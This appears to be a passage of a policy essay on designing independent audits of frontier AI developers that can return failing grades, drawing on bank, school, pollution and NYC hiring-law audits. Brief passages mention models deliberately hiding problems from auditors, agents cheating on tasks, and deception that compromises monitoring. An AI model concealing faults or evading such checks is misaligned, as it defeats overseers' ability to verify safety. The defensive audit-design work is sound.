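The third prediction draws on Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners raised their early concerns about interest-rate risk through advice and conversation. Similarly, an AI auditor can record a problem as a recommendation without triggering any penalty. The accord's timetable makes it even more likely that auditors will do this, because they can't easily find a breach of standards that the company hasn't set yet.

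For the fourth prediction, a change should count as loosening only if a model that would have failed under the old text passes under the new one. Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025 supports the prediction, while OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against it.

The fifth prediction rests on what second looks found in three of the earlier cases:

| Second look | Failing according to the official rater | Failing according to the second look | Ratio |
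|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's re-grading of small banks | 2.4% | About 21% | 9 |
| Evaluators' private opinions of teachers, 2012–13 | 6.6% | 27.1% | 4 |
| Back-checks in Gujarat under the old rules | 15.5% of readings | 44.3% of readings | 3 |

These ratios are probably higher than average, since researchers tend to re-check ratings that they already distrust.

### A test on New York City's hiring law

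New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, so its law offers an early test of these predictions. But the law's record was already public when the predictions were made, so a good fit supports them less than a correct forecast would.

Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received certain notices. The department began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. The auditor must be independent, but the employer hires it, so the arrangement resembles Gujarat's old rules.

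The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Under the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so a tool can't fail the audit. The city's rules also let the auditor decide much, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

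Few employers posted audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in the fall of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody knows how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a human conclusion, so two employers could use identical software and have different obligations. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered.

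Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors had told other researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of one employer that had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8.

Withholding an unfavorable audit can cost an employer less than publishing it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while publishing a bad ratio could help someone win a larger discrimination case. An employer can therefore get much of the benefit of auditor shopping by hiring an honest auditor and hiding an unfavorable report.

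A larger collection gives a less flattering picture of the tools. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered 116 audits from 44 reports posted by November 2024, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference from the earlier study is arithmetic. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that a report contained at least one would be

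1 − 0.977³⁰ = 0.50, or about 50%.

An audit is a smaller unit than a report, so this doesn't explain the whole gap.

The 53% figure is evidence that auditors hired by the client don't always hide bad news. They often published unfavorable numbers under a law that didn't penalize such results. But for one auditor that stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of a tool failing. This fits the first prediction, though employers may have withheld any failing reports.

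The same auditor passed some tools without knowing the race or sex of most applicants. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also screened 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40/150, or 27%. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

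Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all these applicants belonged to a single group, which is unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Some of the audits resemble Gujarat's invented pollution readings. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real records, and some auditors used scores they had generated with a random-number function. An audit of those scores cannot show how the tool treats real applicants, even if every calculation is correct.

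### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city hadn't used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted its technology office.

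This fits the fifth prediction, and the ratio of 17 to 1 is higher than in any earlier case. But the 17 are only potential violations, and one company may account for several of them. On the other hand, all 32 companies had published an audit, so they may well have been more careful than employers that published nothing.

The city relied mainly on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff tested its 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

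City officials replied that they had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations, but an agency that looks for few violations will find little such evidence. The officials accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. They declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had found.

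The law doesn't fit the second prediction's pattern of a severe start. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action in the first two years, and the comptroller found that such actions had been rare. Compliance may have weakened anyway. The researchers had 25 audit reports for 2023 and found 2024 successors for only 13, although some employers may have stopped using the tool or posted the new report where it was hard to find.

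Enforcement may get stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff and is interested in algorithmic decisions. If fines follow, the law's strictest period will have started in its fourth year or later, after public criticism. The CRA's strict years also followed public criticism, so this would be further evidence that strictness depends more on public criticism than on how new a law is.

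The law is a poor test of the other two predictions. It has no threshold to loosen, and its audits mostly report ratios, so they contain little criticism that an auditor could soften into a recommendation.

### Why hiring tools are an imperfect guide

In some ways, the hiring law's record is probably too pessimistic a guide to AI audits. An employer can quietly decide that the law doesn't cover its software, but the leading AI developers are well known. If one of the six signatories of the White House accord failed to hire an auditor, reporters would notice within days. Most employers also rent their tools from vendors, so neither they nor their auditors can normally examine the model or its training data, whereas a frontier developer owns its model and could open it to an auditor. The European Commission also has far more power over AI developers than a city department with limited resources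 has over employers.

In another respect the record may be too favorable, because hiring bias is much easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe. An auditor with complete data can calculate an impact ratio by division, and a second auditor should get the same answer, but no similar calculation shows whether a company could keep control of a dangerous model. The city's reviewers seem to have missed most of the potential problems in short documents made up largely of tables, and an AI auditor's file will be longer, more technical and much more open to argument.

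## Designing an AI audit that can return a failing grade

No hiring tool can fail the bias audits under New York City's law. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. The center also warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

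An AI audit that developers can fail requires at least eight design choices. In the table, "experimental" means researchers ran a randomized trial, "observational" means they compared cases without randomizing them, and "argument only" means nobody has tested the idea directly. All of the evidence comes from outside frontier AI.

| Design choice | Proposed rule | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment of the auditor | An outside body assigns the auditor and pays from a common fund | Experimental, as part of a package |
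| Standards | The auditor sets the pass mark before testing | Observational |
| Scale | A few grades for each part, plus "not established" | Observational |
| Consequences | Penalties grow with the problem | Observational, indirect |
| Publication | The auditor publishes a grade for each part | Observational, weak |
| Back-checks | A second team repeats a random share of the work | Experimental, as part of the same package |
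| Protection for strict auditors | Developers can't remove or easily sue them | Argument only |
| Expiry | Old grades lapse | Argument only |

### Who picks and pays the auditor

A public body could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer at random and pay a flat fee from a fund that all the developers pay into. The Gujarat trial is the only experimental support for this, and it tested assignment and payment together with back-checks. Some observational evidence also supports it. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies had more business at stake.

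Higher pay probably isn't enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were fairly likely.

The assignment could last for a fixed term, perhaps three years, with no renewal. The auditor would have time to learn how the developer works, and its strictness wouldn't affect whether it kept the client. During the debate over the 2002 accounting reforms, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

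Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter qualifications might help her business, but the gap is serious. Until someone else assigns the auditors, each company could let its independent directors choose its auditor and promise to explain publicly if it ends the contract early. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because directors also want the company to do well.

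### Fixing the standard before the test

Before testing starts, the auditor should write down each question, how to measure the answer and what result counts as a fail. For example, a safeguard against biological misuse might fail if any of three expert teams gets around it within 40 hours. The evidence for fixed cutoffs is observational and comes mainly from Thomas's re-grading, in which the one CRA test with fixed cutoffs showed the least inflation.

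Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar practice, which scientists call pre-registration. They also want auditors to be free to widen an audit when they find something unexpected. An audit can allow both if auditors may add tests at any time but must report every test they planned, including any they dropped. The auditor could file the plan with an overseer and publish it later, because a developer that saw the exact tests in advance could train its model to pass them.

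The plan also has to cover missing evidence, so that gaps in the record don't lead to a pass. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors in some other fields already do.

### The scale and its consequences

School reforms suggest that a longer scale wouldn't produce many more failing grades. Three grades for each part of the audit may be enough: meets the standard, falls short, and falls seriously short. Auditors also need a "not established" result for when they lack the time, access or methods to decide. Otherwise an inconclusive audit can have the same effect as a pass, as Apollo's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 did.

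If the only possible penalty is to block a valuable release, an auditor will hesitate to fail anything. Penalties could instead rise in steps:

| Result | Automatic consequence |
|---|---|
| Falls short on a minor part | Public notice, and 60 days to fix the problem |
| Falls short on a critical part, or misses the 60-day deadline | The developer turns off the affected feature or limits who can use it |
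| Falls seriously short on a critical part | No release until the model passes a new test |

Evaluators seem more willing to give low grades when less depends on them, though the evidence is observational and indirect. Examiners often failed large banks on investment, where a fail seldom changed the overall grade, and school evaluators gave more low grades in the middle of the year, when the stakes were lower. But those low grades also had little effect, so even the mildest response to a failing audit grade needs a deadline that someone enforces.

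In a related proposal, Conti-Brown and Feinstein want bank regulators to publish how each CRA grade would affect each type of application to expand. Congress and reporters could then see if regulators kept approving applications from badly graded banks.

### Publishing each finding

Publishing a grade for each part of an audit would show where a developer fell short, which an overall grade can hide. It's less clear whether publication makes auditors stricter, because the rise in low CRA grades around the time of disclosure could have had other causes.

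The published record should include failures that the developer has since fixed. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and developers to work together, and would let developers fix problems before the results are published. Early fixes are good for safety, but if the report shows only the final result, readers can't calculate how often developers fail. An entry such as "failed June 3, passed a new test June 20" would record the failure without explaining how testers broke the safeguard.

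### Making leniency unprofitable

Suppose that an auditor gains *G* from a false pass, mostly through future business, and loses *L* if a second team exposes it. If the chance of exposure is *p*, leniency doesn't pay when

*pL* > *G*.

Suppose a false pass brings a gain of $2 million and a second team has a 20% chance of checking it. If the check always exposes a false pass, the loss from exposure must exceed $10 million to make a false pass unprofitable on average. If the second team recognizes only 60% of the false passes it checks, the chance of exposure falls to 12% and the loss must exceed $16.7 million.

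Taking back the audit fee would be far too small a penalty. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit of a frontier developer might cost about $1 million. They also note that auditors typically have far less capital than developers, so many couldn't pay a $10 million penalty. If an auditor can lose at most $3 million, including income from future work, the chance of exposure must be above 67% to deter it. Honest auditors don't need this much deterrence, but a system that relies on honesty alone may end up like Gujarat's old audit system.

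Checkers can raise the odds without doing more work. Instead of repeating one audit in five, they can repeat a random fifth of the findings in every audit. If an audit contains five false findings and each has an independent 20% chance of a check, the chance that the checkers catch at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67%.

If catching one is enough to trigger the full penalty, a loss of about $3 million now outweighs a $2 million gain.

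An auditor who needs only one false finding to pass the developer has a 20% chance of being caught. Checkers should therefore always repeat the findings closest to the pass mark and choose the rest of their sample at random. They also need the same version of the model that the auditor tested, with the same settings, because a later version might behave differently.

Some findings are easy to repeat, such as how often an agent cheats on a set of tasks. For findings that depend more on judgment, the second auditor could review the same evidence and interview the same people without seeing the first auditor's conclusion. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the standard is too vague, even if neither auditor was lenient.

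### Planting faults for the auditor to find

Back-checks can miss a problem that both teams overlook. An overseer could test for this by planting known faults in the material the auditor examines, such as by disabling a safety filter in a test copy of the model or removing an incident from a copy of the company's log. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind by Rahman, in which someone secretly changes the conditions to see whether the monitor reports the change. In Gujarat, they considered back-checks a good substitute because pollution already varied from day to day.

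If an auditor finds 6 of 10 planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%. If the true rate were 26%, the auditor would find six or more faults only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88%, the auditor would find six or fewer about 2.5% of the time. Finding 60 of 100 faults would narrow the interval to about 50% to 70%.

The detection rate is the *d* in the earlier formula for how much a pass is worth. Suppose that 20% of developers are deficient and that auditors never fail a sound one. If *d* is 60%, a developer that passes has a 0.08/0.88, or 9%, chance of being deficient. Given the interval for *d* from ten planted faults, that chance could be anywhere from 3% to 16%. Ten faults are therefore too few to certify an auditor, though finding none of them would be reason to doubt the auditor.

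The overseer has to plant the faults, because a developer could pick ones that its auditor was sure to find. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, particularly if a model is deliberately hiding a problem. In that case, the measured detection rate is too high, and an auditor with a poor score is probably even worse at finding real faults.

### Protecting strict auditors

A lead auditor who expects an angry call from a developer's chief executive has a reason to soften a report, even if a public fund pays the fee. No experiment shows how best to prevent this. A reasonable start would be to send developers' complaints to an official who has no say over the auditor's pay or next assignment, and to record every grade that changes between the draft and the final report. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank needed a lot of evidence to lower a grade but none to keep it, so auditors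 should also have to justify a pass in as much detail as a fail.

Developers could also sue auditors. Brundage and colleagues worry that an auditor might turn down the riskiest work for fear of a lawsuit over an honest report that hurt a company's share price. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice, while careless auditors would remain liable.

In research on financial auditing, audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Signing makes it harder to spread the blame for a false pass, but it also makes it easier for a client angry about a failing grade to blame the auditor who signed. Signatures therefore make most sense together with the other protections.

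### Letting old grades expire

An AI audit can go out of date within weeks because the developer may give the model a new tool or loosen a filter. Brundage and colleagues propose listing the conditions on which each audit's conclusions depend and automatically downgrading the conclusions when those conditions change. They suggest reviewing slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts continuously.

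An expired grade should become "not established", neither a pass nor a fail. If the old pass stays in force until the next audit is finished, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank, the developer benefits from every delay. If an expired pass becomes a fail, a developer could fail because the auditor was slow.

The difficult part is deciding which changes should cancel a grade. If every small update does, developers will have almost no valid grades and customers will start to ignore expiry. If the developer decides, it will be tempted to call large changes small. The auditor could specify these changes in advance, such as a new tool or a set rise in a model's score on a dangerous task, and software could check for them.

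### Grading developers on a curve

Conti-Brown and Feinstein propose a more direct remedy for universal passing. Bank examiners would have to rate a third of banks below average, a third average and a third above average. Examiners could also label the worst banks Substantial Noncompliance and the best Outstanding. Even a captured regulator, or one that dislikes conflict, would have to rate some banks below average. A bank whose performance stayed the same could also see its rating fall as its competitors improved.

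Conti-Brown and Feinstein acknowledge an objection to relative grading, that it is arbitrary to fail some students in a class where everyone has mastered the material. They reply that such criticisms don't apply to banks, but their reasons concern competition, teamwork and morale rather than arbitrariness. Neutral labels such as "below average" help somewhat, but Conti-Brown and Feinstein also suggest requiring a grade at or above the median before a bank can join a financial holding company, which would attach a real penalty to a relative grade.

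Grading on a curve could still be about right when there are many banks. Suppose each bank has an independent 20% chance of being deficient and examiners must fail the worst 20%. Among 1,000 banks, between about 175 and 225 would be deficient in 95% of cases, so failing 200 would seldom be far off.

With five AI developers, the same rule fails exactly one. One fails even if all are safe, and four pass even if none is. The chance that exactly one is deficient is

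5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.41, or 41%.

Even if a grading curve matched the true long-run failure rate, it would usually fail the wrong number of developers. The assumption that developers fail independently is also doubtful, because they use similar methods and may share weaknesses. If they do, it would be more common for all of them, or none, to deserve a fail.

A curve might also discourage developers from sharing safety discoveries, since a developer that helps a rival could end up in last place. Conti-Brown and Feinstein can dismiss this worry for banks, because they want banks to compete for borrowers in neglected areas. But Brundage and colleagues count the spread of good safety practices between AI companies among the main benefits of auditing.

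Ranking could still help decide which developers get the most scrutiny. If the lowest-ranked developer received the next in-depth audit, an undeserved last place would take up the developer's staff time but wouldn't block a release.

### The AVERI proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for such audits. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The nonprofit has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as an action-oriented think tank that plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become an auditor.

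The paper's eight principles cover the choice of risks, a focus on the whole company, levels of assurance, access, continuous monitoring, independence, rigor and clear reporting. The focus on the whole company is especially useful for preventing false passes. An auditor might correctly find that a developer's best-known product is safe but miss a riskier model that only employees use. Or the public version might be secure, but thieves could copy the underlying model from a poorly protected data center.

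The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can support. Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
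| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; decision records; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

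Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

These levels describe the auditor's confidence and are not grades, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. If a company did not have to publish the result, it could truthfully advertise an AAL-2 audit that went badly. A clean result at AAL-1 is weak evidence that the company concealed nothing, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

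The independence rules bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, bar audit firms from also consulting for it, and require a cooling-off period for people who move between the two. Audit firms should also avoid depending heavily on any one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If an auditor's only clients were the six companies in the White House accord, and they all paid equal fees, each would account for about 17% of its fees, which exceeds both levels. Brundage and colleagues recognize this difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

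They don't settle who should pay. They require payment from someone other than the developer only at AAL-3 and above, and list insurers, regulators and industry levies as possible sources. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Stan reported that the companies in the accord are due to have hired their own auditors by the same date.

The next table compares the proposal with the main causes of inflated ratings:

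| Cause | What Brundage and colleagues propose | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble for strict raters | Legal protection for audit work; arbitration of disputes | How to protect an individual auditor's career |
| Regulatory capture | An oversight body with varied funding and many board members from outside the industry | Whether governments will create it and give it real power |
| Coarse scales | Reports that state scope, confidence and reasoning | What grades to give and where the pass mark lies |
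| Firms that choose and pay their rater | Disclosure, standard contracts and limits on dependence | Who chooses and pays at AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Rules rewritten after failures | Criteria fixed before each audit | How to compare results after the criteria change |

The oversight body would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies and was part of the 2002 reforms. The new body could revoke an auditor's credentials. As one inspection method, Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This resembles a back-check, but they don't say how often it should happen. If audits were rarely repeated, the penalty needed to deter leniency would be more than most auditors could pay.

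The proposal is strongest on access and weakest on what happens after a bad result. This is partly deliberate, because Brundage and colleagues treat the safety standard as a separate question from how to audit against it. But without a pass mark, even an auditor with excellent access can only describe what it finds. Under the proposal, the company may also publish the public summary itself if the auditor attests that it is fair, but it would be safer for the auditor to publish it.

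### A drift monitor

Even a well-designed audit may become more lenient over the years. A drift monitor would be a small, permanent program to detect this, run by someone other than the auditors or the developers. Nobody appears to have built one for AI, so the case for it rests on argument and on what researchers learned by re-grading bank files.

Each year, the program would mix findings from the latest audits with findings from earlier ones. Staff would remove names, dates and original grades, and experienced auditors would then grade the mixed findings. They would grade each finding rather than each developer, because six audits with 20 findings each give 120 grades to compare.

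Suppose that auditors fail 30% of findings in the first round and 10% in the third. Blind re-grading could produce either of these results:

| Share of findings that fail | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Original auditors | 30% | 10% |
| Re-graders, if developers improved | 30% | 11% |
| Re-graders, if auditors relaxed | 30% | 28% |

With 120 findings per round, a gap between 10% and 28% is unlikely to be chance, but a gap of three or four points could easily be.

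Blinding will be imperfect because an expert may recognize an old model from its abilities and might then judge it by the standards of its time. The re-graders' standards may also drift, so the program should include the same set of old files every year and check whether new re-graders grade them as earlier ones did. Back-checks should run alongside the monitor to find problems that were never recorded in the file.

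The monitor would also track rule changes. Whenever a developer or regulator changed a threshold, the auditor would report results under both the old and new rules for at least three years, as the Federal Reserve did in a limited way when it restated one year of its large-bank ratings. Everyone could then see if a model passed only under the new rule. The developer could still argue, perhaps correctly, that the old rule was mistaken.

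Double reporting works only if the auditor keeps running the old test and saves the raw results. Otherwise, a developer could make the comparison impossible by dropping the test. If the old test is very expensive, the auditor could run it on a sample of models.

### What the design would cost

The need for secrecy is the first obstacle to this checking. Each back-check exposes sensitive material to a second team, and the drift monitor needs an archive that spies or criminals would want to steal. Auditors could do most of the work inside the developer's offices and store only redacted files elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on a way to protect both the model and the tests during an evaluation, but so far only with small systems that aren't in commercial use.

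Staffing these audits is a bigger problem than funding them. At $1 million each, six AAL-2 audits would cost $6 million a year, and repeating a fifth of the work would add about $1.2 million. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would have to audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to do some of the work and limiting recent AI company employees to narrow technical tasks. In such a small field, back-checkers will often know the people they are checking, so hiding the original auditor's name would help.

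More tests also mean more false fails. If a sound developer faces 20 tests, each with an independent 1% chance of failing it by mistake, the chance of at least one false fail is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18, or 18%.

Requiring two independent failures on the same test would cut this to about 0.2%. But if each test catches a real fault 60% of the time, requiring two failures would cut detection to 0.6², or 36%. Following a first failure with a more thorough test would be better than repeating the same one. The developer should also have a chance to correct factual errors, and its response should be published so that readers can see what changed the auditor's mind.

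Thorough audits also take time. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and developers may release several models in a year. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors can save time by examining a company's governance and security throughout the year and testing only what is new in each model before its release.

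Delaying a release can make people less safe when the new version repairs a dangerous flaw in the old one. Developers should be able to release an urgent fix immediately and have the auditor test it within, say, 30 days. To stop them from using this exception for ordinary releases, it should cover only changes that add no new abilities.
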